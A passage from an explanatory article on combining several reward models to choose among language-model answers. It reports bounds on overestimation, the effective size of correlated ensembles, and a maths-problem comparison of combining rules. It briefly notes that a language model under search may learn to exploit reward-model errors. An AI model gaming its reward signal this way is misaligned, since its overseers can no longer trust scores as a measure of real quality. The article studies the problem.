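provided that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. The expected loss from choosing the wrong answer is at most twice this. If the search reacts to earlier scores, the condition must still hold at every step given those scores, which is doubtful when a language model is learning to exploit the errors.

The bounds held in all 120 simulated settings. But the loss from choosing the wrong answer was never more than about 12% of its bound, so the bound is far above the likely loss.

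In tests with real reward models, correlation reduced an ensemble of four models from three families to the equivalent of about 1.5 independent models ($r\approx0.56$). With 32 answers per prompt from each of two small language models, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overestimate from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss from choosing the wrong answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

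The figure of 1.5 may be too low because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, and any independent noise in that model looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Comparing the ensemble with two outside measures removes this distortion if the measures' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. But the choice of measures matters a great deal. The rank correlation between two candidate measures was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

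In another test, they avoided this difficulty by using 120 maths problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them.

| Rule for combining the scores | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model, chosen on other problems | 9 |
| CARE, which models shared causes of the scores | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
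| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on the error covariance | 13 |
| Perfect selection | 44 |

The differences between the ensemble rules are too small to show that any of them is better than the mean. Using all five reward models together increased the share of correct selections by an average of 2.8 percentage points over using one alone (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), but most of the available correct answers still went unselected.

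Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error from 80 pairs of answers to these problems. The limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

For the travel assistant, an ensemble can reduce errors caused by different random starting points or different samples of past bookings. It can't help if every member leaves out comfort, because they will all score the same cramped flight too highly. The assistant would do better to show the person the trips its search selects and learn from their reaction. Coste and colleagues collected all their preference data in advance, and they leave open whether ensembles help as much when people keep judging new answers during training.
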